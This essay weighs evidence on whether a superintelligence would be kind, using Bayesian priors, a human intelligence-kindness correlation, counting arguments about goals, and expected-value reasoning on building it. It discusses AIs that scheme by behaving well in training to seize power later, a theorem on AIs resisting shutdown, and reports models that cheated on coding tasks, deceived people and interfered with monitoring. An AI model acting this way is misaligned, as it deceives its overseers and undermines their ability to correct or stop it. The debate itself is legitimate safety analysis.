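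Employees' fears aren't measurements, and people who are worried may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. A powerful model can also be hard to control because it is better at getting around restrictions, even if it is no more likely to try. But unlike outsiders, employees have seen these models at work. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

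## How strong a prior does the evidence support?

Nobody has measured most of the numbers needed to turn the link between intelligence and kindness in people into a probability that a superintelligence would be kind. The inputs below are only illustrations, but they show which numbers matter most.

### Extending the human line

A correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and kindness is generous, since most measured correlations with caring about others are close to zero. If both traits follow a bell curve, the smarter of two random people is also the kinder one with probability

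1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. With *r* = 0.2 this gives 56%, only a little better than a coin toss.

This link barely helps us choose the kinder of two neighbours, but extending the same straight line to a mind 10 standard deviations more intelligent than the average person makes a kind superintelligence nearly certain. The line puts that mind's expected kindness at 0.2 × 10 = 2 standard deviations above the human mean. Minds that intelligent would vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or 0.98, so this one would have only about a 2% chance of being less kind than the average person.

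The two results differ only because the calculations use different gaps in intelligence. Two random people differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the second calculation uses a gap of 10. The larger gap magnifies any error in the correlation by the same factor.

| Correlation | Chance that the smarter of two people is kinder | Expected kindness of the 10-standard-deviation mind | Chance that this mind is less kind than the average person |
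|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | +2.0 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 53% | +1.0 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 52% | +0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| −0.07 | 48% | −0.7 | 76% |

In the pooled personality studies, the correlation between intelligence and altruism is −0.07. Hardly anyone would take this as proof that a superintelligence will probably be unkind, and the 2% warrants the same suspicion.

These figures also assume that the linear trend continues far beyond the range of the data. If growth were linear, a five-year-old who is 110 centimetres tall and growing 6 centimetres a year would be five metres tall at seventy. Among the Finnish conscripts, the fall in crime with rising intelligence levelled off less than two standard deviations above average intelligence.

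The figure of 10 standard deviations is also a problem, because IQ only ranks people against each other. Ten standard deviations above average is an IQ of 250, which about one person in 10²³ would reach. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The most intelligent of the 8 billion people alive today would score about 195. If a machine outperformed that person at everything, we still couldn't tell from the scale whether to put it at 7 standard deviations or 700.

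### Evidence that both hypotheses predict

Bayes' rule shows how much the link between intelligence and kindness in humans should change someone's mind. The "any mind" hypothesis is that intelligence produces kindness in any mind, and the "human causes" hypothesis is that it does so only in minds with something like our instincts and upbringing. Suppose someone starts with 10% on "any mind" and 90% on "human causes", or odds of 1 to 9.

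Both hypotheses predict that smarter people will tend to behave better. Say that "any mind" gives this finding a probability of 0.9 and "human causes" gives it 0.7. The new odds are

(0.9 / 0.7) × (1 / 9) = 1 / 7

so the probability of "any mind" rises from 10% to 12.5%. Further studies of the same link in people would hardly help. They could make us completely sure that the link exists, but its existence is only 9/7 times likelier under "any mind".

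It matters what the researchers measure. Suppose the probability of a clear link between intelligence and caring about others is again 0.9 under "any mind" and 0.7 under the other hypothesis. The probabilities of finding no clear link are then 0.1 and 0.3, so that result would cut the odds to 1 to 27 and the probability of "any mind" to less than 4%. The real findings on care are too mixed to justify the full cut, but they support a smaller one.

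A very capable AI that had learned from results alone, with no human writing and no safety training, would be much better evidence. One such AI could be more informative than data on another million conscripts. If it turned out kind, and that had only a 10% chance under "human causes", the probability of "any mind" would rise from 12.5% to 56%.

### If the link doesn't carry over

A superintelligence could also be kind for reasons unrelated to the human link, most obviously because engineers trained it well. Let *w* be the probability that the link carries over, either because it holds in any mind or because the machine has picked up the human causes, perhaps from human writing. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is kind if the link doesn't carry over. Counting a mind as kind if it is at least as kind as the average person, and borrowing the 98% from the straight line,

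P(kind) = *w* × 0.98 + (1 − *w*) × *q*

| | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 5% | 7% | 14% | 52% | 90% |
| *w* = 12.5% | 14% | 21% | 56% | 91% |
| *w* = 50% | 50% | 54% | 74% | 94% |

When *w* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *q*. Someone who puts *q* at 90% can be optimistic without any studies of people, while someone who puts it at 2% gets most of their hope from *w*. Even that hope depends on the generous correlation, because with a correlation of 0.05, the 98% drops to 69% and the 21% in the table drops to 17%.

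### Counting possible goals

People who put *q* very low often do so by counting possible goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, groups 14 arguments by 12 speakers that end with a superintelligence eliminating humanity. Their shared reasoning includes the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small mistake in an AI's goals could be disastrous. In its example, an AI controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one or the other, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An AI could share the first three values but give the crash a 1. It would agree with people about three of the four outcomes, but it would crash the trains because it values that outcome most. If people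 regard no outcome as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement can rule out every goal of this sort.

Cross and colleagues point out that they have proved only that such goals exist. Suppose training set the value of the crash at random between 0 and 1. The AI would prefer the crash only if that value were above 0.9, which has a 10% chance. With 50 kinds of disaster and a separate draw for each, the chance that at least one value exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But an AI that had learned to dislike crashes would probably dislike all 50 kinds of disaster, so the answer depends on whether its mistakes are independent.

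*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a more specific counting argument, about AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme in this way, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. If more goals lead to scheming than to scoring well without it, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

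Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. The number of rules that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules fail on the other problems. By that argument, the network should have learned one of the failing rules, but it learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately made networks that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, by rewarding that failure, but ordinary training doesn't tend to find such networks.

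Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we list the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

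Goals have the same problem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals by treating every way of swapping its values among the possible outcomes as equally likely. If people do well in 10 out of 1,000 outcomes, 1% of such agents will prefer one of those 10 to every other outcome. If someone describes the same future with only four outcomes, and people do well in one, the figure is 25%.

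Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this against a well-known theorem about AIs resisting shutdown. Roughly, the theorem is that most goals favour keeping options open, and an AI that has been shut down has none. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a huge network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep. By the same method of counting options, most goals would now favour entering the network. A sensible AI would presumably see that being in the network is much like being off. If so, the number of states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original case either.

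Thorstad also considers his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of possible preferences that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. This is a fair point about a person with a normal upbringing. Thorstad extends it to a superintelligence because he thinks it would be good at moral learning, but learning what is right gives it moral competence, and *q* depends on its motivation.

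### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the counting argument say Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, and far more settings of those numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one. If we count settings instead of rules, we should expect the network to learn addition. Whether we should expect it to learn kindness then depends on whether kindness is simple. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the simplest goal would almost certainly be bad for us, and that a capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training.

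Another commenter cited a video-game AI that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there during training. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. The result is encouraging about honest mistakes but less so about scheming, because this AI was far too simple to pretend.

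Carlsmith himself warned that training could outweigh an argument based on counting possible goals. If each of 100 adjustments at least halves the number of remaining goals, together they cut 10³⁰ possible goals to about one. A hundred adjustments are easy to make, but they help only if they distinguish a kind AI from one that is pretending to be kind.

In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, a defender of these arguments claimed that friendly goals are rare under almost any measure that isn't deliberately built to favor them. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. We don't know whether training can produce kindness as easily. The defender guessed that a random superintelligent network has less than one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly,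 then raised this to about 20% for one that starts from human writing and about 50% after further training. These were admittedly the first numbers that came to mind, but they show that the count contributed little to the final estimate.

So a count can't justify a *q* near zero, but its failure doesn't justify a *q* near one. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising by itself at "perhaps 0.1% or less", partly because they think networks are biased against sudden changes of behaviour. They only sketched this argument, and models that learned to cheat on programming tasks have since gone on to deceive people and interfere with monitoring. Belrose has also suggested that AIs trained on similar data may arrive at similar values, as separate species evolve similar bodies. If so, *q* could be high for AIs that learn from human writing, provided the shared values are good.

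Engineers can partly control *q*, unlike the human correlation. It could be 80% for a company with good methods and time to use them, and 10% for a rival that skips the work, so no single value is right for every superintelligence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that even careful estimates in such cases are a different kind of probability from a bridge's failure rate. Engineers can test many bridges of the same design, but we have no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

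### The burden of proof

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps in the case for worrying about AI he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He wanted an argument that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously unkind. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter and that we learn very little from hearing that something is possible.

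According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it. "Default" here means what will happen unless someone prevents it. This prediction needs as much support as the prediction that a superintelligence will be kind. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the danger seriously but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting the chance of disaster above 98%.

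A 50% prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on dividing the future into exactly two possibilities. But when deciding whether to build a superintelligence, wrongly expecting it to be kind is much worse than wrongly expecting it to be unkind. A forager who is 95% sure that a mushroom is safe still shouldn't eat it, and doesn't have to prove that it's poisonous before leaving it alone.

Suppose a kind superintelligence would be worth 100, an unkind one would cost 1,000, and not building one is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of kindness, building it is worth

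100*p* − 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above 91%. At 90%, a kind outcome is nine times as likely as an unkind one and building is still a mistake. Someone who thinks disaster would cost only 100 needs just 50%. Waiting also has a price, since a kind superintelligence might cure diseases that kill people in the meantime, but if a few years of work could raise *p* from 90% to 99%, the value of building would rise from −10 to 89.

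There may also be more than one superintelligence. If companies built ten, each with an independent 95% chance of being kind, the chance that all ten would be kind would be only about 60%. Training them in similar ways would improve those odds, but it would also make it more likely that all ten would be unkind.
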